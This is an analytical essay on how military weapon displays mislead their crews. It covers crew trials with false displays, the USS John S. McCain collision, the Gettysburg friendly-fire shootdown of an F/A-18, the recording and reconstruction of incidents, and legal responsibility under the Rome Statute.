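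The testers also inject false displays, such as a label that reads MANUAL while the launcher is in automatic. They record whether the crew notices, how long the crew takes to intervene, and whether the launcher fires at something it shouldn't. The table gives invented results for 40 false displays, each of which leads to a wrongful launch after ten seconds unless the crew stops it.

| Result | Cases | Share |
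| --- | --- | --- |
| Crew noticed and stopped the launch | 18 | 45% |
| Crew noticed but acted too late | 12 | 30% |
| Crew never noticed | 10 | 25% |

The manufacturer could truthfully report that crews detected 75% of the false displays, even though the launcher fired wrongly in 55% of the cases. The useful figure is the other 45%, which measures the share of errors that the operator catches. An analyst grading the software would otherwise have to guess this share. The testers also need runs with a correct display, because a crew that stopped every launch would catch every error but be no use against a real missile.

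Pentagon rules already require something close to this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning trials by typical users under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Each programme sets its own pass mark. The manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it doesn't cover the language models that Maven uses to answer analysts' questions.

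### Why demonstrations go better than service

If half the runs in a trial contain a false display, the crew soon learns to distrust the screen. In service, a crew might see only one false label a year, and people tend to miss things they seldom encounter. Testers could make faults rarer in the trial, but with one fault in every 100 runs, they would need 4,000 runs to observe 40 faults. A less expensive compromise is to have crews work full eight-hour shifts, with one fault at an unpredictable time in each. Observing 40 faults then takes 320 crew-hours, and some of the faults occur in the early morning, when the crew is tired.

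Real trials have often given crews too much warning. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a government audit of Aegis tests. Threats could come only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the test range tipped off crews that something was about to happen. Crews could therefore work out roughly where and when a threat would come and what type it would be. The tests hardly examined whether crews could tell if an approaching aircraft was attacking at all, which the crew of Vincennes had to decide. The auditors finished their interviews before Vincennes shot down an airliner, so hindsight did not affect the answers.

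The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found a similar problem in a 2010 trial of new Patriot software. According to its report *Patriot/MEADS*, the crew knew in advance that testers would try to break into the system, which biased the results. The office recommended including such attacks in ordinary testing. It also found that, seven years after the shootdowns in Iraq, Patriot was too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

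Trials with users can also come too late to change the design. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the Aegis contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He told Ding that he had argued fiercely for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, much the same information that Admiral Crowe suggested adding after the Vincennes shootdown. RCA's managers reasonably objected that screen space was short, operators already had a lot to read, and the radar's beam was too broad vertically for a reliable calculation. They also said the Navy had never asked for it. By Jaffe's account, the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. A trial with a mock-up and a few air controllers could have tested both sides of the argument before anyone wrote the code.

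### How many clean trials are enough

Let p be the chance of a wrongful engagement in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
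| --- | --- |
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 60,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |

A run of 300 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. One failure in the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, or roughly one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. (The rate was higher among aircraft that flew near a battery.) Showing by trials alone that a new version was at least that safe would take 60,000 runs without such an error, or 20,000 crew-hours at 20 minutes a run.

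The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Suppose ten crews complete 30 clean trials each. If the failure depends on a misunderstanding that a crew either has or doesn't have, the testers have ten observations, not 300. Ten clean crews are compatible with as many as 26% of all crews having the misunderstanding.

A more practical approach is to measure the software's errors and the crew's errors separately. Automated tests can run the software millions of times to estimate how often it labels an airliner hostile, and a few hundred crew trials with injected errors can show how often the crew catches the mistake. If the software mislabels one airliner in 10,000 and the crew catches half of these errors, one in 20,000 goes uncaught. This works only if the injected errors resemble those the software makes in service, which is hard to establish for a new weapon.

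### The USS John S. McCain

One of the best-documented failures of a military control screen involved a ship's steering, but the same problem could arise on a weapon. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. A misunderstanding shared by much of the crew contributed to the failure. The steering had been working throughout, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its inquiry.

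The ship's touch-screen controls for steering and speed were part of a system meant to let as few as three sailors run the bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the McCain received the system in 2016 and that it soon began raising false alarms. In August 2017 it issued 63 alerts, mostly about steering. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust the system and often ran it in backup manual mode, which gave more direct control.

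Backup mode also removed a safeguard. Normally, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved from one to the other. In backup mode, either station could take it alone, so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. As entries in a mode table, the rules were roughly these:

f(computer-assisted, lee helm takes steering) = (wait for the helm to agree, computer-assisted)

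f(backup manual, lee helm takes steering) = (move steering at once, backup manual)

At about 5.19 a.m., Sanchez saw that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to manage steering and speed together. Bordeaux had steered the ship alone only six times before. Sanchez ordered another sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, to take over speed control at the neighbouring station, the lee helm. During the transfer, somebody also moved the steering to the lee helm. The safety board, whose findings are reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, concluded that this was probably done from the lee helm itself. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor all denied touching the control. Both screens showed which station was in charge, but in green text only slightly larger than ordinary print, and neither Bordeaux nor Mitchell noticed it.

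Bordeaux turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. He had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to counter the current, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. Without that correction, the ship began to drift left.

The transfer had also uncoupled the throttles for the two propeller shafts. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, Mitchell moved the port throttle. Moments earlier this would have slowed both shafts, but now it slowed only the port shaft, and the starboard shaft pushed the ship harder to the left. Sanchez could see that the rudders were at zero and did not understand why the ship was turning.

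The crew then tried an emergency procedure. The bridge and a steering station in the stern each had a large red button that took control for that station, but many of the crew believed the bridge's button sent control to the stern. When an officer ordered the stern to take over, sailors pressed both buttons, and control went to the stern, back to the bridge, and to the stern again. After each transfer, according to The Diplomat (2017), the rudders moved to the angle set at the station that had taken control. The angle set at the stern was 33 degrees left. The tanker struck three minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux reported the loss of steering. The safety board concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if someone had pressed the bridge's override button at the start.

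The board found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the watch was acutely fatigued, especially Mitchell. The board also found that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". According to Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, it noted that mechanical throttles give operators immediate feedback by touch. A sailor who pulls back one of two levers can see and feel that the other has not moved. The Navy itself found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency.

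Training and design are hard to separate here, since a clearer screen would have needed less training. But ordinary testing could have found the problem. If testers had frozen a simulation and asked several of these sailors what the red button did, they would have heard the wrong answers within an afternoon.

The Navy removed Sanchez and his second-in-command from their posts and charged Sanchez with homicide. It dropped that charge, and in May 2018 he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a reprimand and forfeited $6,000 in pay. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training sailors on the system, had received at most an hour's instruction on it. He also pleaded guilty to dereliction. The judge refused his request to keep his rank, which would have been worth about $200,000 in retirement pay. Bordeaux lost pay and rank. The Navy also fired or forced out five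 more senior commanders, including four admirals. When Miller and colleagues published their investigation in 2019, nobody who had developed or deployed the controls was known to have faced consequences.

After the collision, the Navy sent every destroyer new instructions. It warned that crews could transfer control by accident, and required captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, as Sanchez had ordered on the morning of the collision. In 2018 the Navy made captains certify that their crews knew how to transfer control. The safety board recommended using backup mode only in an emergency.

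The controls themselves took longer to change. In fleet surveys, sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, called the touch-screen design "just overly complex" and said that no specification had governed the layout of the bridge. The Navy planned to install the first physical throttles in summer 2020 and to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years, which would put the last refits some nine years after the collision.

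### When an update changes the rule behind a label

The manual on board the McCain was three years out of date. The contractor had kept improving the system, so the controls differed from ship to ship. Mitchell had come from a cruiser with a quite different console. The Naval Safety Command calls these differences between ships "configuration variance" and warns that a sailor qualified on one version may not be able to operate another safely.

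The same thing can happen on a single weapon when its software changes. On the fictional drone described earlier, an operator's approval to fire lasts 10 seconds. Suppose an update extends this to 20 seconds because radio links have been slow. The button looks the same and is still labeled "Engage", and nobody reprints the manual. An operator approves a shot at 14:02:07, loses the link, and tells people near the target that they will be safe after 14:02:17, but the drone can now fire until 14:02:27.

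An update can also make a weapon better on average but worse in particular cases. The Patriot software tested in 2010 performed better than its predecessor against some types of threat and worse against others, so a crew that relied on its experience of the old version would have misjudged how well the new one handled some threats. Sometimes crews have to work around a fault because the software is not changed. In 2014 the Navy found that a component of the type of navigation system used on the McCain malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships. The Navy told sailors to delete some ships from the system before they reached that limit, which left them with an incomplete picture of the traffic around them.

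A retest should depend on what has changed.

| What the update changes | What to retest |
| --- | --- |
| Mode rules, timers or defaults | Search the control logic again, issue a new mode table, and repeat the freeze questions with crews who trained on the old version |
| Labels, colours or layout | Repeat the false-display trials, including with people who still use the old version elsewhere |
| A detector's training or threshold | Score it on images its developers have never seen, and inject its typical new errors into crew trials |
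| Sensors or data links | Check alignment, track numbers and the displayed age of each track |
| Who can take control | Try every transfer in every mode, including one that somebody starts by mistake |
| Nothing an operator would notice, according to the developer | Feed the same recorded inputs to both versions and explain every difference |

Before a unit installs the update, its crew also needs the new manual page, practice with what has changed, a version number on the screen, and a way to return to the old version. The Department of Defense's manual covers part of this by requiring programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new testing after fielding, and testers to support ways to detect problems and revert to an earlier version.

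Strictly speaking, any change to the software resets the count of clean trials to zero, but no military will run 3,000 crew trials for a monthly update. Comparing the old and new versions on recorded inputs is therefore important, because it can show that most of the software behaves as before, so crews can spend their limited time testing the parts that don't.

### New test rules and a smaller test office

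Besides the 2024 manual, the Pentagon published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) in February 2025 and a companion for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) that September. Both cover testing during development, when a bad interface is still fairly cheap to fix.

In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office, which issued the manual, cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services' own test agencies still run most of the trials, but the cut left the office with about half as many people to check whether those trials were realistic, at a time when the manual had added to their work.

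More of that checking may now be automatic. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It requires the test office to have testers work alongside the automated systems that build, check and release new software, and to accept validated automated results as evidence if they are realistic enough. Automated tests suit the control logic, since a computer can repeat the search for unexpected launches after every change, but they can't show what a tired crew believes a label means.

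The instruction also covers code that AI writes. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat such code as "unverified input" and remain accountable for it. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and the project must record which models and versions it used. These rules are sensible, but how well they protect depends on what counts as safety-critical. A programmer might see the drone's longer approval time as a fix for slow radio links. A second programmer could review that change and find no error in the code without realising that operators had memorised the old figure.

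### The case for fielding faster

Slow updates can kill people too. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The battery's software lost precision the longer it ran. Ding reports that specialists knew about the fault and had developed a patch, but did not give it priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Those soldiers could have been saved by faster delivery of the patch, or by an earlier trial in which crews used the system as they did in the field, which would have shown the specialists that their assumption was wrong.

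Ding's example of a quick software fix that worked comes from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force's planning software began to fail as the number of flights grew, and its developers fixed it within 12 hours, using feedback from its users. They could probably move so fast because they routinely tested each version with users. But a bad fix to a launcher may go unnoticed until the launcher fires, whereas a bad fix to flight-planning software mostly delays aircraft, and planners can spot it in time.

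The Pentagon now wants this kind of speed for weapons that destroy drones. Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 tells officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). It calls for a single process to authorise tested systems for operation within days or weeks instead of months. It also tasks a joint task force with storing shared hazard assessments, so that each service need not start from scratch. Hegseth argues that drones are already flying over US bases, and that the department should not delay protection through "self-imposed restrictions".

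According to Vincent, a corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. It also routes completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser and removes a line about coordinating fielding reviews with a deputy general counsel.

Sharing hazard assessments and recording the risks of delay are good ideas. The faster authorisation is meant for systems already tested, so the memos do not abolish operator trials. But they create an incentive to approve systems, because an official who holds back a launcher when crews misread its mode label must now report a risk of inaction, while the rule does not require one who approves it to report a matching risk. The department could correct this by having officials record the known risks of approval on the same form, along with how many crew trials the current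 software version has had and how many false displays the crews caught in time.

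## Recording and reconstructing an incident

After a real incident, investigators have to use whatever the weapon recorded to work out what its screen showed, unlike testers, who choose the false display they inject. After the Tornado shootdown, investigators had to rely mainly on the Patriot crew's memory because the battery's data recorder was apparently off.

### What a record must hold

To establish whether a display and a weapon's behaviour differed, an investigator needs eight kinds of data covering the same minutes.

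| Record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor inputs, including IFF replies and data-link messages | What information reached the weapon |
| Internal state | The mode, and the position and identity the software gave each track |
| The image on each screen | What the operator could have seen |
| Operator inputs | What the operator selected, typed and approved |
| Software version | Which rules the control logic followed |
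| Configuration | Settings such as display filters, thresholds and time limits |
| Known faults | What the manufacturer and the crew already knew was unreliable |
| Synchronised time | The order in which all of this happened |

The record should also include the voice circuits, because a crew gets much of its information over headsets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Defense's inspector general called for standardised recording of data, voice and, where possible, video at US air-defence centres. Without such recordings, the department might not be able to reconstruct its response to a future air incident.

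A recording of the screens may seem unnecessary, since software draws every image from the internal state. But the image depends on other things as well:

image = g(internal state, display settings, delay)

Here g is the drawing software. A log of the internal state does not record the settings or the delay, and anyone who relies on it has to assume that g has no faults. Suppose the fictional launcher's log shows that a track changed from "unknown" to "friend" at 14:05:10, and that the crew pressed "fire" at 14:05:13. The log alone would suggest that the crew knowingly fired at a friendly aircraft, but if the console updates identities every five seconds, the screen may still have read "unknown" when they fired. They may also have zoomed in so far that the label was off the screen. The tapes from Vincennes had the same gap, since they recorded the airliner's correct altitude but not what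 the captain had called up on his console.

A recording of the image doesn't prove that anyone looked at it. Operator inputs and voice recordings can help show whether someone did. If someone selects a symbol and reads its altitude aloud, they have almost certainly seen it.

Limited storage is a weak reason to leave the screen image out of the recording. A compressed recording of one screen at five megabits a second takes up 54 gigabytes a day, so 20 consoles would produce about 32 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on a few hard drives. A small drone can store less, but the operator's tablet can record its own screen.

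Recorded times show which of two events came first only if they differ by more than the clocks' combined error. If the launcher's and console's clocks could each be wrong by two seconds, the three-second gap in the example would not show whether the label changed before or after the crew fired.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had spent hours firing drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group. Early on 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s as they came in to land. The two men in the leading jet ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers picked them up. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser also targeted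 a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The Navy released a 152-page investigation report on 4 December 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on the carrier group's mishaps.

The cruiser Gettysburg had three main electronic ways to recognise a friendly aircraft. Mode 5 is the current encrypted form of IFF. Link 16 is a radio data link over which each aircraft automatically reports its position and identity. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) pools radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted report, states that all three had known problems during the deployment. Business Insider reports that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's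 core interoperability system early on, affecting identification and tracking among other functions.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on several IFF faults. Some IFF video was "stale", presumably meaning that old replies stayed on the screen as if they were current. Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear, and an operator cannot tell whether the ship failed to display a reply or the aircraft never sent one. IFF data also failed to correlate with CEC, so the ship could receive a good reply without attaching it to the right track.

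The timeline below combines Shukla's chronology with Air Force Times' summary of the investigation. Times are in UTC, three hours behind local time, so the shootdown falls on 21 December.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| The week before | Watch log records an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day; Link 16 drops out repeatedly |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, which stays down until just after 21:00 |
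| Last five hours before the shootdown | IFF fails and the crew reset it five times, without reporting this to the carrier group |
| 21:51 | All the strike aircraft are back on the carrier, but air-defence patrols and tankers are still flying |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks, which carry the label "unknown" |
| 23:24 | The cruiser announces an engagement and fires the first missile |
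| About 40 seconds later | It fires the second missile |
| 23:25 | The carrier group's lawyer notices "blue", or friendly, tracks where the supposed missile had been; someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until almost 23:30 | The carrier group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre was changing as the jets returned. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar on the carrier's early-warning aircraft had a fault. The War Zone adds that the reduced coverage lasted until shortly before the engagements. The reduced coverage may explain why two aircraft that had been airborne for hours appeared as new tracks at 23:23. A new track has no history, so the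 software could not have carried over an earlier identification.

Air Force Times places both launches between 23:25 and 23:26, up to about a minute later than Shukla does, although both rely on the same investigation. That difference is longer than the 40 seconds between the missiles. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators found the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have stopped the second shot. Whether he had a realistic chance depends on whether the blue tracks appeared before or after that missile left, which can't be determined from times rounded to the minute. Of the almost five minutes without a cease-fire order, only the first 40 seconds could have affected the second jet, while the rest mattered for the third aircraft.

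### Three official explanations

The Navy explained the shootdown in the investigation, in a press release and at a briefing for reporters, with a different emphasis in each.

| Where | Main explanation | What it covers on equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation | The captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and people at several levels could have prevented it | Lists IFF and Link 16 faults among the circumstances |
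| Press release | Too little integrated training, a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group | Nothing on IFF or software |
| Briefing | The same failures of training and procedure, plus software faults | An IFF problem across the fleet; more than $55 million spent on correcting Aegis since the shootdown |

("Forceful backup" is the duty to speak up when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.)

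These explanations are compatible, since a captain can fire unreasonably at a track that faulty software has also failed to identify. But anyone who read only U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), would conclude that better training was enough. At the briefing, a Navy officer said the IFF interoperability problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but "across the board", so better-trained crews on other ships would still have had unreliable screens.

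The $55 million is poor evidence of how much the software mattered that night. It covers Aegis deficiencies found over a long period in which more than 30 warships fought in the region, and the officials gave no separate figure for IFF. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to reconcile with its own list of faulty equipment, unless "mechanical" is meant to exclude software.

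According to The War Zone, the investigators criticized the captain partly because they held that he had been able to understand and mitigate the ship's faulty IFF and Link 16, as well as the crew's poor proficiency. That criticism is reasonable for a fault that his crew had been resetting all evening, but much less so for a software defect that nobody had told the crew about.

### Display fault, unreported fault or human error

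The best evidence of a fault on Gettysburg's side is that the carrier group's lawyer could see friendly tracks at about the time the cruiser was firing at them. Both jets also appeared as "unknown", and two aircraft are unlikely to lose their transponders independently on the same approach. The Navy never recovered the jet that Gettysburg hit, a US official told The War Zone, so nobody can now test its equipment. The second jet landed safely, so technicians could have tested its transponder the same night.

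The label "unknown" was accurate in the sense that the software had not identified the aircraft and did not call them hostile, but it could be misleading. A track can be unknown because an aircraft failed to answer a working IFF system, which is mild evidence of a threat, or because the ship's IFF isn't working, which is no evidence at all. If both look the same on the screen, the operator has to remember whether the system is working. A label such as "unknown: IFF unreliable" would have alerted the incoming watch to the problem.

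Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account of the software in February 2025, ten months before the investigation came out. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the part of Aegis that handles identification: Mode 5 replies, identity reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the ship's own electronic-warfare operators. One of those operators recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through.

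Eyer's account is unofficial and relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the later evidence well. The long Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the shootdown, yet the investigators still listed a problem with the aircraft's identity reports and found that the crew had wrongly believed the link was working. These findings make sense if the link was up but some of its messages did not reach the screen. Eyer also mentions a competing explanation, that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 when the missile hit.

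Eyer writes that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch and will not fire at a target that answers correctly. If Mode 5 replies did get stuck in the software, the fault would have both removed the friendly label from the screen and disabled this safeguard against a wrong label.

Other evidence suggests that people knew about faults but did not pass them on. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over at the watch change did not know the IFF had malfunctioned, although the previous watch had evidently been resetting it. The carrier group did not know either. Shukla quotes a standing order that all US units have "fully operable IFF systems". The cruiser was breaking this order, and no one outside the ship was aware of it.

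The Navy's reporting rules may have contributed to this. A manual that Shukla cites defines a reportable "casualty" as a fault that the crew cannot correct within 48 hours. An IFF system that fails 11 times a day and recovers after each reset might never meet that definition, even though it is unreliable for much of the day. A rule based on the number of failures in a day would make those faults reportable.

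Eyer blames the Navy's engineering command, which he says delivered the software with significant faults and did not disclose them to the ship. He also criticises the ship for failing to report that CEC was out of action. The crew could have reported the CEC outage, but they could not have known about a defect that the engineers had not disclosed.

Much of the remaining evidence points to human error, some of it well before the missiles were fired. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a planned ten-day joint exercise had been cut to two days for lack of a refuelling ship. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike. Its crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive patrols. Some on board believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would naturally lead them to assume that an unknown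 track heading for the carrier was a missile.

There were still clues that the leading jet was not a missile. Shukla gives its speed as 300 knots and its height as 2,000 feet, while anti-ship cruise missiles usually fly faster and much lower. The jet had also already checked in with the carrier for landing. The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. According to Eyer, one person on the carrier did announce over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently enough for anyone to act on it.

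That finding is persuasive for the group as a whole, because the carrier's staff had friendly tracks in front of them and nobody had to interpret an ambiguous label. It is less certain for the captain, because information can be "available" somewhere on the ship without appearing on the screen he is using, as with the electronic-warfare operator's report. Not repeating that report aloud was human error only if the operator had some reason to doubt that the button worked.

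### What the Navy withheld

The Navy redacted the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the investigators' conclusions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *FOIA Records* lists the grounds on which the command can withhold material, including classified information, internal deliberations and personal privacy. A redaction could therefore cover a weakness that an enemy might exploit or just a sailor's name.

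The published accounts lack facts needed to judge how much the display was at fault. They do not establish whether IFF was working at 23:23 or what the consoles of the captain and the two officers involved in the decision showed. They also do not report whether the automatic query went out before each launch, or which of the software's faults the engineers had known about. The Navy has good reason to withhold the details of IFF, but disclosing whether investigators had a recording of the screens would give away much less.

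The disciplinary outcome is also mostly secret. Captain Justin Hodges, who had commanded Gettysburg since February 2023, handed over to Captain John Lucas on 30 January 2025. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word "relieved", which can suggest a dismissal but is also the Navy's ordinary term for a handover. Officials called the change normal rotation, according to SOFREP's *USS Gettysburg Welcomes New Commander After December Mishap*, and there is no public evidence that the Navy dismissed Hodges over the shootdown. Two months after the shootdown, the Navy removed the captain of the Truman following a collision and announced that it had lost confidence in his ability to command.

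A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved". The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the measures ranged from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification until they requalified to administrative procedures under military law. The official added, "I don’t feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Outsiders can see who was blamed for the McCain collision, because those punishments are public, but not who was blamed for Gettysburg. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, made the clearest public admission, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and low proficiency.

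### A method for any incident

Investigators can start by replaying the recorded sensor and operator inputs through the software version and configuration used during the incident. If the replay produces the internal state in the log, the record is probably complete. If it doesn't, either the record is missing something, such as a manual change to a setting, or the software's behaviour depends on timing that the replay didn't reproduce.

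Investigators can then change one input at a time. For Gettysburg, they could rerun the replay with every Mode 5 reply delivered, and once more with every Link 16 identity report delivered.

| Label with Mode 5 restored | Label with Link 16 reports restored | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Friend | Either system alone would have identified the jets, so both had to fail |
| Friend | Unknown | Only the IFF fault explains the label |
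| Unknown | Friend | Only the Link 16 fault explains the label |
| Unknown | Unknown | Neither repair alone would have been enough |

Replaying the crew's recorded inputs works only until the replayed screen first differs from the one the crew had. After that, the crew would probably have pressed different buttons, so the recorded inputs no longer apply.

Investigators then compare the recorded image with the software's internal state, moment by moment. If the software had identified the jet as a friend but the screen still read "unknown", the fault lies in the display. If both read "unknown" but the sensor record contains a valid reply, the fault lies between the receiver and the track. If the image read "friend" and the crew fired anyway, the display did not misidentify the jet, though it may have been hard to read.

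Investigators then have to ask what a trained operator could have noticed in the time available. According to Shukla's times, about a minute passed between Gettysburg detecting the tracks and firing. Because those times are rounded to the minute, the interval could have been anywhere from a few seconds to nearly two minutes, so investigators need the ship's log for the exact figure. The operator's time also starts when a clue appears on the screen, which may be later than when the software received it.

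Clues tend to look obvious to people who know how an incident ended. A fairer way to judge the crew is to replay the recorded screens in real time to other trained crews, with the same briefing slides and after a similar number of hours on watch. Some runs should contain real missile attacks, and testers should change the location and call signs so that nobody recognises the case. If nine crews out of ten fire at the friendly jet, replacing the captain will do little to prevent another shootdown. If only one does, the original crew's preparation or judgement becomes the more likely explanation, although with so few crews tested, the true proportion of crews that would fire could still be as high as 39%.

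## Deciding who is responsible when display and behaviour differ

Suppose a replay shows that a ship had received a valid friendly reply while its captain's screen still read "unknown". Who is responsible for the deaths still depends on which legal test applies. A criminal court considers what a person knew and intended, while military discipline depends on whether the person took enough care. A claim against a state depends on whether its forces broke a rule, often regardless of what any individual was thinking, so the state can be responsible even if the false display completely clears the operator.

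### What an operator must have known

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, a person normally commits a crime only with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, intent means wanting to cause it or being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeal judges interpreted those words as requiring awareness that the consequence is virtually certain, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

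Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the required intent or knowledge, but its text doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. An operator who fires at an airliner, sincerely believing it is a fighter, has not intentionally attacked civilians, even if a more careful person would have noticed the error. The prosecution can still dispute that the belief was sincere, and a screen recording would be good evidence. If the label read "friend" and the operator said it aloud before firing, a claim of mistake would be hard to believe.

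Some courts require only recklessness. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that reckless attacks on civilians could count as wilful. Under that approach, a court could convict an operator who saw a serious chance that the symbol was wrong and fired anyway.

Known error rates make the virtual-certainty test harder to apply. Suppose an officer approves a list of 50 strikes, knowing that each has an independent 10% chance of being aimed at a civilian. No single strike is virtually certain to be wrong, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The officer therefore lacks intent if the test applies to each strike, but has it if the test applies to the whole list. The second reading would also cover almost any long air campaign, since every commander knows that some strikes will hit the wrong target.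 The first seems closer to how prosecutors charge these crimes, which is one reason that criminal law is a poor tool for controlling a system like Lavender.

The duty of precaution is stricter than the criminal test. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A breach of this duty violates the laws of armed conflict but is not necessarily a war crime. What is feasible depends partly on the display, so a better display can expose its operator to more blame. If an operator has two minutes and the age of an identity is one tap away, not checking it is difficult to defend. If the console never stored the age, the operator could not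 have checked it, and responsibility moves to whoever chose the console.

### Commanders

A commander who orders an attack knowing that the target is civilian is directly responsible for it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute separately makes a commander responsible for crimes committed by subordinates under the commander's effective control, if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

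Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate, so it may not cover a commander who ignored reports of a faulty screen, even though "should have known" is a much easier standard to meet than virtual certainty. If the false display led the operator to make an honest mistake, the operator committed no crime of intent, so there is no such crime for which the commander can be held responsible under Article 28.

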